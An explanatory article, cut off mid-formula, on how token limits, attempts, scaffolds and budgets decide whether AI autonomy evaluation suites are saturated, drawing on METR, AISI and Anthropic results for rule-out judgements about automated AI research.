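# How token limits, attempts and agent scaffolds decide whether an autonomy suite is saturated

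## Autonomy suites, budgets and the two meanings of "saturated"

An autonomy suite is a set of tasks that tests whether an AI agent can complete long technical work, such as AI research engineering, without human help. AI developers run these suites on new models, as do outside evaluators such as METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AI research gets the most attention because a model that can do it alone might speed up AI progress. In the system card for its model Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic warns that progress could become so fast that present ways of assessing and containing risk stop working. The company therefore watches for a capability threshold it calls AI R&D-4, which a model would cross if it could do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works remotely.

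A suite's score, which bears on such a threshold, depends on the model and also on how many tokens the agent may use, how many attempts it gets and the software that runs it. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, Anthropic measured a gap of 6 percentage points between the set-ups with the most and the least computing resources. Token limits can matter more. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software-engineering tasks by about 25%.

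### One task and one trajectory

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, is an example of a research-engineering task. The rules fix the hardware (eight Nvidia H100 GPUs) and the target, a loss of 3.28 on held-out web text. Loss measures how badly the model predicts text. Contestants can change everything else, including the architecture, optimizer, data loading and schedule. Since May 2024 they have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under 2. METR (2026) ran six models as agents on the contest, each starting from the March 2026 record of 85.56 seconds.

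A trajectory is one run of an agent on one task, from the first prompt until the agent stops. In the speedrun, the prompt explains the rules and the goal. The model reads the training script and writes an action, such as a change to the learning-rate schedule and a command that launches a training run. The software around the model executes the command and returns the output, in this case a time and a final loss, as new text that the model reads before writing its next action. This loop continues until the agent submits or hits a limit. In METR's test, GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants of the solution. METR gave each agent 32 GPUs for parallel experiments, let it score intermediate versions any number of times, and spent up to $10,000 per run over five days.

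The AI company Prime Intellect ran a variant of the contest that counts training steps instead of seconds, described in *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*. Each agent gets a rulebook, the training script and one message with instructions to keep beating the current best and never ask for input. To claim a record, the agent must train its recipe eight times on seeds it cannot change, and a frozen script then checks the average loss.

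### The parts of the protocol

Evaluators choose all these conditions, and together the conditions make up the protocol.

The token budget is the most tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) an agent may use in one trajectory. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) counts input, output and reasoning tokens, and allows 5 to 30 million per trajectory on its five main benchmarks. A time limit caps the hours elapsed. An agent can reach it before using up its token budget, since waiting for a training run takes hours but uses hardly any tokens. Usage can also be measured in money. In most of METR's speedrun trajectories, experiments made up 70 to 90% of the cost, so a token count alone would have missed most of it.

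Attempts come in two forms. An evaluator can start several trajectories afresh, or let the agent resubmit within a single one. Where fresh attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses both the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds and the chance that all *k* succeed, which is *p*^*k* for an agent with success rate *p*. An agent that succeeds three times in four has a 98% chance of at least one success in three attempts and a 42% chance of three successes. Best-of-*k* extends the first measure to tasks with graded scores. The evaluator, the agent or some other selector picks the best of *k* attempts, and only that attempt counts.

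Feedback is what the agent learns about a submission while it can still act on it. McFadyen and colleagues compared two conditions. In one, the agent learned only that the system had saved its answer. In the other, called oracle feedback, it learned whether the answer was correct, and the trajectory ended at the first correct answer. The speedrun has feedback built in, since anyone with the GPUs can time a training run.

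The scaffold, or harness, is the software that gives the model tools, manages its context and decides when it stops. ReAct, a common and simple design, has the model alternate between reasoning and acting. METR's speedrun scaffold also nudged agents to continue up to a large token limit, because agents often declare themselves finished before they have tried very hard. A model can take in only so much text at once, so when a trajectory grows too long, the scaffold replaces the older turns with a summary written by the model. This is called context compaction, and without it a budget of 10 million tokens may be of little use. McFadyen and colleagues triggered compaction at 130,000 tokens.

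The scoring rule comes last, and it is pass or fail on some tasks and a continuous measure, such as seconds saved, on others. "Elicitation" is evaluators' term for the whole effort to get a model to show its full ability. A score always depends on both the model and the protocol.

### What a score can rule out

Developers mostly use autonomy suites to rule out dangerous capabilities. They pick tasks that any model with the capability should be able to do, and set a rule-out threshold, a score below which they conclude that the model lacks the capability. Anthropic set the threshold for one of its internal research suites low enough to be confident that scores below it rule out AI R&D-4. Scores above it call for "closer scrutiny".

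A model that could replace a junior researcher would do well on scaled-down versions of that researcher's tasks, so a model that does badly on them cannot replace one. Doing well does not show that a model can, because the tasks are easier than the job. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the tasks in METR's suite as self-contained and well specified, with success criteria that a program can check, and adds that agents did worse on messier work. The speedrun's maintainer would merge roughly 70% of the ideas from the two best agents in METR's test, yet described the changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs". The speedrun tests making a fixed script faster, which is part of research, but it does not test deciding what is worth training.

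Bayes' rule shows how lopsided the evidence is. Write *C* for "the model has the capability". Then

odds(*C* after the score) = odds(*C* before) × P(score | *C*) / P(score | not *C*).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of capable models would score below the threshold by bad luck, and 60% of incapable ones would score below it. A low score then divides the odds that a model has the capability by 12, while a high score multiplies them by only about 2.4. As models improve, more of those without the capability clear the threshold, so the second factor falls towards 1.

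The 5% is the weak point because it holds only if the protocol gave a capable model enough resources to succeed. If the budget is so small that half of all capable models run out of tokens before they finish, a low score can at best halve the odds that a model is capable, even if every incapable model fails. Claiming that a capability is present (rule-in) requires evidence from outside the suite, such as performance on real projects.

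### Ceiling and plateau

People use "saturated" for two different things, and a good deal of confusion comes from that.

In one sense, a suite is saturated when scores hit a ceiling, which means they are so high that the suite can no longer be used to answer the question it was built for. Anthropic tells engineers that saturation occurs when an agent passes all the solvable tasks. Its Opus 4.6 system card uses the word more loosely, for evaluations that no longer provide useful evidence for ruling the capability out. A model can reach that point well short of a perfect score, because it only has to clear the threshold. METR (2026), in its February progress report, calls its expanded suite "now nearly saturated" and says that it needs longer tasks. Whether a score is a ceiling depends on the question. The speedrun, for example, has no maximum score, so it reaches a ceiling only relative to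 a line that an evaluator draws, such as the human record.

In the other sense, "saturated" means that a larger budget no longer raises the agent's score noticeably. A capability curve plots the score against the tokens or money the agent may spend, and McFadyen and colleagues call performance "compute-saturated" where this curve reaches a plateau. The plateau can be at any score. In The Last Ones, an AISI cyber range (a simulated network that the agent attacks) with 32 steps and a cap of 100 million tokens, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the much newer Claude Mythos Preview were both compute-saturated before the cap. Sonnet 4.5 levelled off at a low score, while Mythos Preview levelled off at a high one, closer to the task's ceiling.

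So an evaluator has to settle two matters separately: whether the score is over the line, and whether the curve is still going up.

| | Curve flat | Curve rising |
|---|---|---|
| **Score low** (under the rule-out threshold) | The suite is not at its ceiling. The score is evidence that the model lacks the capability, as far as this protocol can elicit it. | The score is only a lower bound. It rules nothing out beyond the tested budget. |
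| **Score high** (over the threshold) | The suite is at its ceiling for ruling out. More compute will not change that, and the capability remains unproven. | The suite can no longer rule out at this budget or a larger one. It may still separate stronger models from weaker ones. |

The lower-bound cell causes the most trouble. If *s*(*x*) is the best score an agent reaches with budget *x*, then *s* never falls as *x* grows, so a score measured at *x*₀ is only a lower bound on the score at a larger budget. In METR's speedrun, the gains by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 were only about 1% and 1.5% after re-validation, small compared with what human contestants have achieved. But their curves were still rising at thousands of dollars of spending, roughly linearly in the logarithm of spending, so the small gains don't show where improvement would stop.

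A model can also change rows while its curve rises. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 started Prime Intellect's contest at 3,290 training steps, when the human record was 2,600. It had closed about 41% of that gap after 24 hours and about 82% after 8.7 days. An evaluator who set the threshold at half the gap would have reported a low score after one day and a high one by the end.

The low, flat cell is the only one that supports a rule-out, but it can also be misleading. McFadyen and colleagues warn that an apparent plateau may reflect a cap on turns or a timeout, which extra tokens cannot fix. Grading errors can also keep scores low. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench. The grader had penalised an answer of 96.12 because the expected answer was 96.124991, and some tasks were impossible to reproduce exactly. After Anthropic fixed the bugs and used a less restrictive scaffold, the score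 was 95%.

### Two opposite errors

Too small a token budget makes a saturated suite look unsaturated. AISI found that the tokens an agent needs grow roughly in line with the time a skilled human needs. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, a one-hour task millions and a one-week task billions. The variation around this trend is large, and AISI has tested it only on cyber and software tasks. But if it holds even approximately, a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first, which matter most for judging whether a model could do a researcher's job. No model that AISI tested completed The Last Ones, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have recorded the task as unsolved and concluded that the suite was far from saturated.

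Selecting the best of many attempts can instead make a suite look saturated when it is not, partly because of noise. Speedrun times vary from run to run, and a curve of the best time so far can only improve. If an agent's edits do nothing and each timing has normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, the best of 30 timings will still look about 2σ faster than the true time. METR saw this with GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, whose raw curves showed progress that vanished when the researchers re-ran the final solutions. Prime Intellect guards against this by requiring the eight-run average to beat 3.27859 instead of 3.28, which should happen by luck alone about once in a thousand tries.

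Selecting the best of several runs inflates scores even when the measurement has no noise. An agent that solves a task in one run out of five reaches 89% on pass@10, which is misleading unless someone can recognise the successful run. In a July 2026 survey of capability metrics, METR suggests treating best-of-k as an elicitation strategy, which seems right as long as the budget counts all k runs.

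A run with too small a budget gives false reassurance about a model. Selecting the best of many trials is the safer mistake when evaluators want to rule out a capability, because staying under the threshold with the best of 30 trials is stronger evidence than staying under it on average. But it can raise a false alarm and perhaps lead evaluators to retire a suite that still works.

### The time horizon

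Both errors carry over into the best-known summary of autonomy scores. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR takes over a hundred tasks, among them those of RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, and launches six runs per task. It then fits a logistic curve to success against human time *t*:

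P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b* log *t*)).

The 50% horizon is the *t* at which the curve crosses one half, so log *t* = *a*/*b*. The 80% horizon is shorter. Both refer to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model with a two-hour horizon does not necessarily succeed half the time on each two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and was inconsistent on the rest.

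The token budget greatly affects the measured horizon. AISI reports that for the best current models on its narrow cyber tasks, the estimated 80% horizon rose from roughly 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours at 50 million. A suite's ceiling also limits the horizons it can measure, and METR warns that any horizon above 16 hours is unreliable with its present tasks. Some evaluators deliberately keep the budget small for this reason. METR cites an AISI analysis in which success rates without the 2.5-million-token cap were too high to calculate a horizon. Such a cap keeps a suite useful for ranking models, but it also hides successes that would count against a rule-out.

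## Choosing a reference budget

A verdict that a suite is saturated implies a reference budget, the level of spending at which the verdict is supposed to hold, even if the evaluator never states one. Benchmark designers usually consider their own costs when they set limits. *AutoLab* (2026), a set of long research and engineering tasks, gives agents between 2 and 12 hours, as a compromise between realistic workflows and an affordable evaluation. Some of its model-training tasks use small models so that an agent can fit several rounds of work into the limit. These compromises are reasonable for a public benchmark, but a verdict about risk has to be based on what someone would actually spend on the work.

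### Whose spending the test represents

For AI research, that somebody is mostly the developer. In August 2026, about 30,000 Claude agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to company figures published in September and reported in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) sets limits of 4 to 18 hours on its 26 engineering tasks, so one pass over the suite takes at most 257 agent-hours. Running at once, 30,000 agents would use that many agent-hours in about 31 seconds.

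The figure of 30,000 agents shows that a developer could afford far more than the few hundred dollars that many tests allow, but it can't be turned into a budget for a single task. The agents are spread across different problems, and the figure doesn't include how much each one spends. Many also work closely with people. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports from the same account that Claude "leads" only 26% of the work.

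An Anthropic demonstration from April 2026 is a better guide to spending on one problem. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that nine parallel agents worked on an open-ended AI safety problem for a total of 800 hours, using roughly $18,000 of compute. They recovered 97% of the performance gap that the task measured, while two human researchers recovered 23% in a week. At $150 an hour, the rate METR uses for a junior AI researcher, two people working 40 hours each would cost $12,000, so Anthropic spent about 50% more on the agents. This is only one demonstration, and the company that published it sells the model, but it suggests that a developer will spend five figures on one research question.

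A well-funded attacker has a different budget because one success may be enough. METR's July 2026 survey of capability metrics includes a measure for this called cost-of-pass,

*v* = *C* / *R*,

where *C* is the cost of one attempt and *R* is the chance that it succeeds. If attempts are independent and the attacker can recognise a success, *v* is the expected bill for the first one. Suppose an attempt costs $500 and works 2% of the time. The expected bill is $25,000, which a state-backed group could easily pay, yet an evaluator who ran a single $500 attempt would see a failure 98 times out of 100. For an attacker, then, the reference budget should be the total over all attempts, including the failed ones.

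Ordinary users spend much less. Anthropic measured how long its coding agent, Claude Code, works per turn in interactive sessions. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Nearly every percentile below the 99th stayed about the same. A session can contain many turns, so these figures understate what a user spends on a whole project. Even so, a limit of a few hours would cover almost anything such a user asks for in one turn.

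A suite that is far from saturated at the user's budget can be well past saturation at the developer's. An evaluator who wants to rule out a capability should use the largest budget available to any actor the verdict is meant to cover. For AI R&D thresholds, that is the developer's budget, which is probably at least thousands of dollars per task.

### Tokens, turns, hours and dollars

Benchmarks tend to cap whatever is easy to enforce. Terminal-Bench sets time limits of 10 minutes to 3.3 hours per task, with a median of 15 minutes, and SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software-engineering tasks, allows 50 to 250 turns. McFadyen and colleagues found that neither leaderboard specifies a token limit. *EngiWorld* (2026), a benchmark of professional engineering software, limits both time and turns. It allows five hours of wall-clock time, and 200 turns for tasks in a graphical interface or 100 on the command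 line, with up to 300 for its longest workflows.

A turn cap doesn't account for how much work happens in each turn. A model may list the files in a folder in one turn and start an overnight training run in the next, and each counts as one turn. The cap also penalises a model that works in small steps, even if it uses fewer tokens overall.

Agents given the same wall-clock limit can spend very different amounts, although such a limit looks fairer. On OWE-Bench, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol each used 95% of the time limit on average, but Astra spent $235 per attempt and scored 44.2%, while Sol spent $52 and scored 41.2%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash used 56% of the time, spent $1.37 and scored 12.4%. A time limit also rewards parallel work. When METR let its speedrun agents run experiments in parallel instead of on one local machine, the agents spent money on inference roughly twice as fast, though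 METR calls this observation anecdotal.

Token counts show how much a model reads and writes, but a token costs more on some models than on others, and output usually costs more than input. Token counts also leave out the experiments the agent runs. GPU-hours measure those experiments but leave out the model's thinking, and they may include time when the agent held the GPUs without using them well.

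Dollars can combine all of these. If *N*_in and *N*_out are the input and output tokens, *p*_in and *p*_out their prices, *H* the GPU-hours and *g* the price of one, then

cost = *p*_in *N*_in + *p*_out *N*_out + *g* *H*.

Providers often charge less for input they have already stored, which adds another term. Prices also change, so an evaluator who wants a dollar-based result to stay usable needs to keep the token and GPU counts behind it. Published dollar figures do not always cover the same costs. OWE-Bench's figures include only model charges, although seven of its tasks provide a GPU. In METR's speedrun, the $10,000 for a run also covered experiments, which left only about $1,000 to $3,000 for the model itself.

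The limit can also change how an agent works. Cole and colleagues ran six models under eight time limits, ranging from 1/128 of the full limit to the full limit. Every model scored higher with more time, but their ranking changed. The GPT models did best when time was short, while Claude Fable 5.2 gained more from extra time and finished first at the full limit. The Claude models usually stopped on their own after using about the same share of whatever limit they had, so even an agent that never ran out of time could perform differently under a different limit.

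An evaluator can't safely treat an agent's score halfway through an eight-hour run as its score on a four-hour budget, because an agent that expects eight hours may spend the first four differently. METR recommends telling both agents and people their budget and how the evaluator will score them, but adds that the size of the effect is unclear.

In the speedrun variant that counts training steps, the order of models also changes over days. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* covers 153 runs by 18 models and gives results after 24 hours alongside the best results overall. After one day, GPT-5.6 Sol Pro had reached 3,100 steps and the open-weight model Kimi K3 3,125 (fewer is better). Kimi K3 then reached 2,930 after 3.6 days, while Sol Pro reached only 3,058 after 3.4 days. A one-day budget would have ranked these two models in the wrong order for a project that lasts most of a week.

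### Matching the budget to a human's

An evaluator can also give the agent the same resources a person would get, instead of choosing an actor and estimating its spending. RE-Bench, which Wijk and colleagues published in November 2024, is the classic attempt. Its problems are open-ended and require experiments and trial and error, and its scoring gives credit for partial progress. Professional machine-learning researchers worked on the same problems to provide a comparison.

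Over eight hours, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 reached between the 10th and 40th percentile of those researchers, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Can AIs do AI R&D*. But agents were ahead of people at small budgets and behind them at large ones, according to METR's summary, because people gained more from extra time. The percentiles are too old to tell us much about the models of 2026, but the results show why "better than a human expert" has no clear meaning without a budget.

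How an evaluator divides the time also matters. Giving the agents several independent runs and keeping the best result improved their standing considerably, though not to the level of the top experts. For example, a hypothetical agent that has a 10% chance of finding a good solution in the first half hour and then gets stuck would succeed in 10% of eight-hour runs. Splitting the same eight hours into sixteen half-hour runs would produce at least one success 81% of the time, which helps only if someone can identify it. An agent that keeps learning throughout a run would do worse if its time were split this way. Human experts are closer to this case, which is one reason a single long attempt suits them better.

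Whether two budgets are equal also depends on what the people were allowed to use and what the comparison counts. The human experts on RE-Bench could use language models, as *WeirdML Time Horizons* points out, so the baseline is a person with access to an AI assistant. RE-Bench plots scores against time and against money, but its money axis leaves out the cost of compute for experiments.

An agent given the same hours as a human may also get less than a tenth of the money. Eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200 at METR's rate. Claude Fable 5.2 runs cost an average of $105 per task on OWE-Bench, where the median time limit is eight hours.

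Giving the model the same total budget as a human reference leads to a much larger token budget. Suppose the reference is one researcher for a 40-hour week, or $6,000. If experiments take 80% of that, as they might on a speedrun-like task, $1,200 remains for the model. Fable 5.2 used 211 million tokens for its $105, about $0.50 per million, so $1,200 would buy roughly 2.4 billion tokens. That is 80 times the upper end of the 5 to 30 million that McFadyen and colleagues allowed per trajectory on their main benchmarks. The conversion is rough because the price depends on the model and the mix of input and output tokens, but it is unlikely to be wrong by a factor of 80.

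One worry about money-matched tests is that AI progress might mostly reflect higher spending. If the cost of running agents grew faster than the length of the tasks they complete, agents would become less competitive with people even as their time horizons rose. Redwood Research checked this with METR's data by dividing the inference cost of the average successful trajectory by the human cost of the same task. Across successive frontier models, this cost ratio did not rise at the 50% time horizon. With AI spending capped at 1/32 of the human cost, the horizon still doubled about every three months.

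That is good evidence that a budget well below human cost can be enough to track the trend. It is weaker evidence about total cost, because the ratio covers only the inference cost of successful runs. At the 50% horizon, half the attempts fail, so if a failure costs as much as a success, the inference cost per success is twice the figure in the ratio. Failures often cost more, since they tend to run until they hit the limit.

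### Four ways to summarise performance and spending

METR's survey treats all these choices as ways of summarising two curves. One curve, *s*_A(*x*), gives the agent's score after spending *x*, and the other, *s*_H(*x*), gives the human's. *x* can be in dollars, tokens or hours, but comparing the curves requires the same unit for both.

| Metric | Formula | Where it breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| Score at fixed expenditure | *s*_A(*x̄*) for a chosen budget *x̄* | The score is still rising at *x̄* |
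| Score at the practical plateau | *s*_A(*x*\*), where *x*\* is the smallest budget at which the slope falls below a chosen value | The curve never flattens |
| Expenditure at fixed score | inf{*x* : *s*_A(*x*) ≥ *s̄*} for a chosen score *s̄* | The agent never reaches *s̄* |
| Expenditure horizon | sup{*x* ≥ 0 : *s*_A(*x*) ≥ *s*_H(*x*)} | The agent is ahead at every budget |

("Inf" and "sup" here mean roughly the smallest and the largest value that meets the condition.)

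Most benchmarks report the score at a fixed expenditure *x̄*. That score is a good guide to risk if *x̄* is the relevant actor's budget, and a poor one if it is merely what the evaluator could afford. Much of this problem disappears when scores plateau, because any budget beyond the plateau gives nearly the same score. METR took this approach in its original time-horizon study, setting token limits high enough for success rates to level off. On tasks where scores keep rising, the evaluator still has to choose which actor's budget to use.

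Expenditure at a fixed score is the amount an agent must spend to reach a chosen score *s̄*. If *s̄* is set at the rule-out threshold, the evaluator can compare this amount directly with what a developer or an attacker might pay. This seems the most useful of the four for a saturation verdict. If the agent hasn't reached the threshold when the money runs out, the evaluator learns only that reaching it costs more than the amount spent.

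It would be risky to estimate next year's price from how fast prices have been falling. METR sees some reason to think that new models, besides doing the same work more cheaply, also reach scores that earlier models would hardly have reached at any price, so their curves may do more than shift towards lower budgets.

The expenditure horizon is the largest budget at which the agent still matches a person who spends the same amount. Finding it requires a curve of human performance against spending, which is expensive to measure. The horizon can also be unstable when the human and agent curves have similar slopes, because a small change in either curve then moves the crossing point a long way.

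The horizon also differs from the amount of money an agent saves. At the horizon the agent saves nothing, since a person would have achieved the same result for the same money. METR defines the saving as the maximum over budgets *x* of *s*_H⁻¹(*s*_A(*x*)) − *x*, where *s*_H⁻¹ gives the amount a person would need to match the agent's score, *s*_A(*x*). The maximum comes at a budget below the horizon, where another dollar buys as much progress from a person as from the agent.

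### The expenditure horizon on the speedrun

METR tried the expenditure horizon on the NanoGPT speedrun, where public records made it possible to estimate a human curve. It interviewed two contributors who together held 25 of the 82 records. For six of those records, which together made training 9.8% faster, the contributors recalled about 140 hours of work, or roughly 14 hours for each 1%. A language model estimated 10 hours for each 1%, based on the code and discussions. METR multiplied this by 1.58 because the model had underestimated the six records by about that factor. The result was about 16 hours for each 1%, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which METR rounded to $2,500.

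This price stayed fairly stable while the record fell from 3 minutes to 1.5, so METR drew the human curve as a straight line. An agent's horizon is the point where its flattening curve meets that line. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had a horizon of zero because their apparent gains did not hold up when re-tested. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. GPT-5.5's was $2,300, and Opus 4.8's was $3,300, which is the price of about 22 hours of a researcher's time. By April 2026, people had put about $250,000 worth of work into the speedrun.

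METR models research as apple-picking to explain why a second agent run would not produce the same gain again. Agents can find only some kinds of improvement, the low apples, and a second run looks for the same kinds. If the model is right, agents outperform people at small budgets and fall behind at large ones, however much people have already optimised the code. This fits the behaviour of the speedrun agents, which mostly adjusted settings.

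The horizons depend heavily on the price of human progress:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% speedup | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Opus 4.8's horizon is 27 times shorter at $1,000 than at $2,500, and GPT-5.5 takes the lead. METR describes the ranking as roughly preserved, which is generous given that the two models swap places in one of three cases. The speedups vary less. Dividing each horizon by the assumed price gives 0.12%, 1.32% and 1.44% for Opus 4.8, so the last two assumptions give almost the same speedup. The $14,400 figure exceeds METR's $10,000 maximum for a run, and is presumably based on the agent's final score holding without further progress.

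The true human price is probably above $2,500. One contributor reported about 500 hours of background thinking and discussion over the year, which METR did not count. Spread over that contributor's 18 records, this adds 28 hours to each, more than the 24 hours that the six records took on average. METR also left out GPU costs, which matter less because the two contributors spent $3,000 to $4,000 each, or around $300 per record. Including the extra hours and GPU costs would lengthen the agents' horizons, but counting only the changes that the speedrun's maintainer would accept would shorten them, since those changes account for about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's.

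The horizon is also limited in a more basic way as a reference budget for a risk verdict, because it marks the point at which a developer with a choice would rather pay a person. A developer with plenty of compute but too few researchers has no such choice, and may keep its agents running well past the horizon. The horizon is also undefined if agents beat people at every budget, which is the case evaluators most want to detect. METR notes that this would count as automated AI R&D by many definitions if it held across frontier research. METR suggests ratios that still work in that case, such as the human cost of reaching a fixed score divided by the agent's cost.

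### A fixed budget on open mathematics

A run on unsolved mathematics problems shows what an evaluator can and cannot learn from a simple, fixed budget. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, uses 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were all open in August 2026. An agent gets one attempt, limited to $300 and 72 hours, to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which software can check a proof. The set does not test AI research, but it is simpler than the speedrun because there are no training runs to pay for and the score has no noise.

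Of five models, only a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved any of the 68. It solved two, one for $218 in 15 hours and the other for $247 in 16 hours, and its other 66 attempts used up their $300 budget. At the spending rate of the two successful attempts, $300 lasts about 20 hours, so the 72-hour limit played no part in the result. When a protocol has two limits, the evaluator needs to check which one stops the agent.

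The dollar limit was applied wrongly at first because OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices. The software used the rates of GPT-5.6 Sol, which turned out to be about half as high, so attempts that stopped at "$300" had really cost $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom later recalculated the costs and threw out a third solution, which had cost $405. They could not correct the agent's behaviour, though. Astra could see its remaining budget, and the display still showed about $140 left when it had really spent $300, so it had paced itself for a longer run.

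Further attempts with larger budgets and different agent set-ups do not count towards the score. Across all attempts, Astra solved 5 of the 68 conjectures at least once, for over $220,000 in total, compared with 2 for roughly $20,000 in the benchmark run. It solved two of the three additional conjectures in only one of three attempts each, and 172 completed attempts on 56 of the other conjectures produced no solutions.

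With a $100 limit, Astra would most likely have scored zero, the same as the four other models. It solved its two benchmark conjectures every time it tried them, but only two of the ten solutions cost less than $100. The six solutions to the first conjecture cost $47 to $271, and the four solutions to the second cost $154 to $249.

The budget also has to cover translating the argument into Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives an extreme case, in which an earlier AI solution to another Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean. A model may find an argument within $300 but have too little left to formalise it.

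Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by October 29, 2026. Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs. That work took place outside the benchmark's protocol, so the count doesn't show how much was due to higher spending and how much to a better system. Astra's 3% score was accurate at $300 per problem, but it was a poor guide to how many problems would still be open two months later.

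## Varying the token limit and reading the curve

Once an evaluator has chosen a reference budget, it still has to find out whether the score has stopped rising by that point. To do this, it runs every task several times at the highest limit it can afford and records how many tokens the agent had used when it first succeeded in each run. These records show whether each run would have succeeded at any lower limit, so the evaluator doesn't need to repeat the whole suite at 1 million tokens, then 3 million, then 10 million.

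In one example, five runs each have a limit of 10 million tokens. Three succeed, after 0.8, 3 and 9 million tokens, and two fail. With a limit of 1 million, only one of the five would have succeeded, so the curve is at 20% at that limit. It rises to 40% at 5 million and 60% at 10 million.

McFadyen and colleagues write this as a formula. Let *s*_i be the final score of trajectory *i*, which is 1 if any of its submissions was correct and 0 otherwise. Let κ_i be the number of tokens the agent had used when it first reached that score. Then

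*S*_i(*t*) = *s*_i if κ_i ≤ *t*, and 0 otherwise,

and the capability curve is the average over all *N* trajectories:

*S*(*t*) = (1/*N*) Σ *S*_i(*t*).

The formula suits pass-or-fail tasks better than tasks with graded scores. If an agent scores 0.50 early on and 0.55 after 9 million tokens, the formula gives it 0 until the 9-million mark. Plotting the best score so far makes more sense for a research task with a continuous score.

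Agents that know their budget may pace themselves differently under a smaller one, as on OWE-Bench, so a few separate runs are a useful check on any lower budget that matters.

Most of the tokens counted against a 10-million-token limit are repeated text. Each time the agent acts, the scaffold sends the model the whole conversation so far, and a total-token budget counts all of it again. If each turn adds 2,000 tokens, the 50th turn alone uses 100,000, and the total grows with the square of the number of turns. At that rate, 10 million tokens last about 100 turns. The SWE-Bench Pro runs by McFadyen and colleagues roughly fit this pattern. Their 50-turn runs used 473,000 tokens and their 250-turn runs used about 16 million, or 34 times as many tokens for five times as many turns.

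### Gains beyond the usual budgets

McFadyen and colleagues ran six models on five benchmarks, all with the same ReAct scaffold. The models were Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4, released between May 2025 and March 2026. Each model attempted every task five times with oracle feedback and five times without, for a total of nearly 24,000 runs. The researchers also reused AISI's data on two cyber benchmarks, again with five runs per task. Ten models had attempted 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which the agent breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden string, with a limit of 50 million tokens. Five had attempted The Last Ones with a limit of 100 million. Altogether, the study covers 12 models and seven benchmarks.

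For the five main benchmarks, the researchers compared the score at their own token limit with the score at the budget that other evaluators typically use. If a leaderboard limits time or turns instead, they looked up how many tokens their own runs had used by that point. If published budgets covered a range, they measured the gain in score from the upper end.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget → tested limit | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
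|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1M → 10M | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 100 | 64K → 5M | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 86 | 7.3M → 10M | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 16M → 30M | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 100 | 16K → 10M | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The last column divides each gain by the number of tenfold increases between the two budgets. Terminal-Bench scores rose by only 1.3 points, but the budget grew by just 37%, so per tenfold increase they were still rising faster than scores on Humanity's Last Exam. HealthBench scores barely changed while the budget grew 625-fold.

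The FrontierMath gain is the least certain. It rests on only 12 problems, so the 11.7-point gain corresponds to about 14 of each model's 120 runs. The gain also varied by ±11.0 points across models. The problems are public, and newer models may have seen some of them in training.

These results differ from the improvement of about 25% that AISI reported on the same two software benchmarks between 1 and 10 million tokens because the measurements start at different budgets. (AISI doesn't say whether 25% means percentage points or a relative increase.) McFadyen and colleagues counted only the gains beyond the upper end of published budgets, which was already large. On SWE-Bench Pro, they started at 16 million tokens, above AISI's whole range, so none of that improvement appears in the 0.3. On Terminal-Bench, they started at 7.3 million, above most of AISI's range.

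The 7.3 million figure is a generous starting point because it corresponds to Terminal-Bench's longest time limit, 3.3 hours, while the median task allows only 15 minutes. The lower end of the published range, 932,000 tokens, is probably closer to what most tasks get. An evaluator who copies the default time limits could therefore miss much more than 1.3 points.

### The growth rate at the limit

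To decide whether a curve has levelled off, McFadyen and colleagues look at the last doubling of the budget:

*g* = (*y*(cap) − *y*(cap/2)) / log₁₀ 2,

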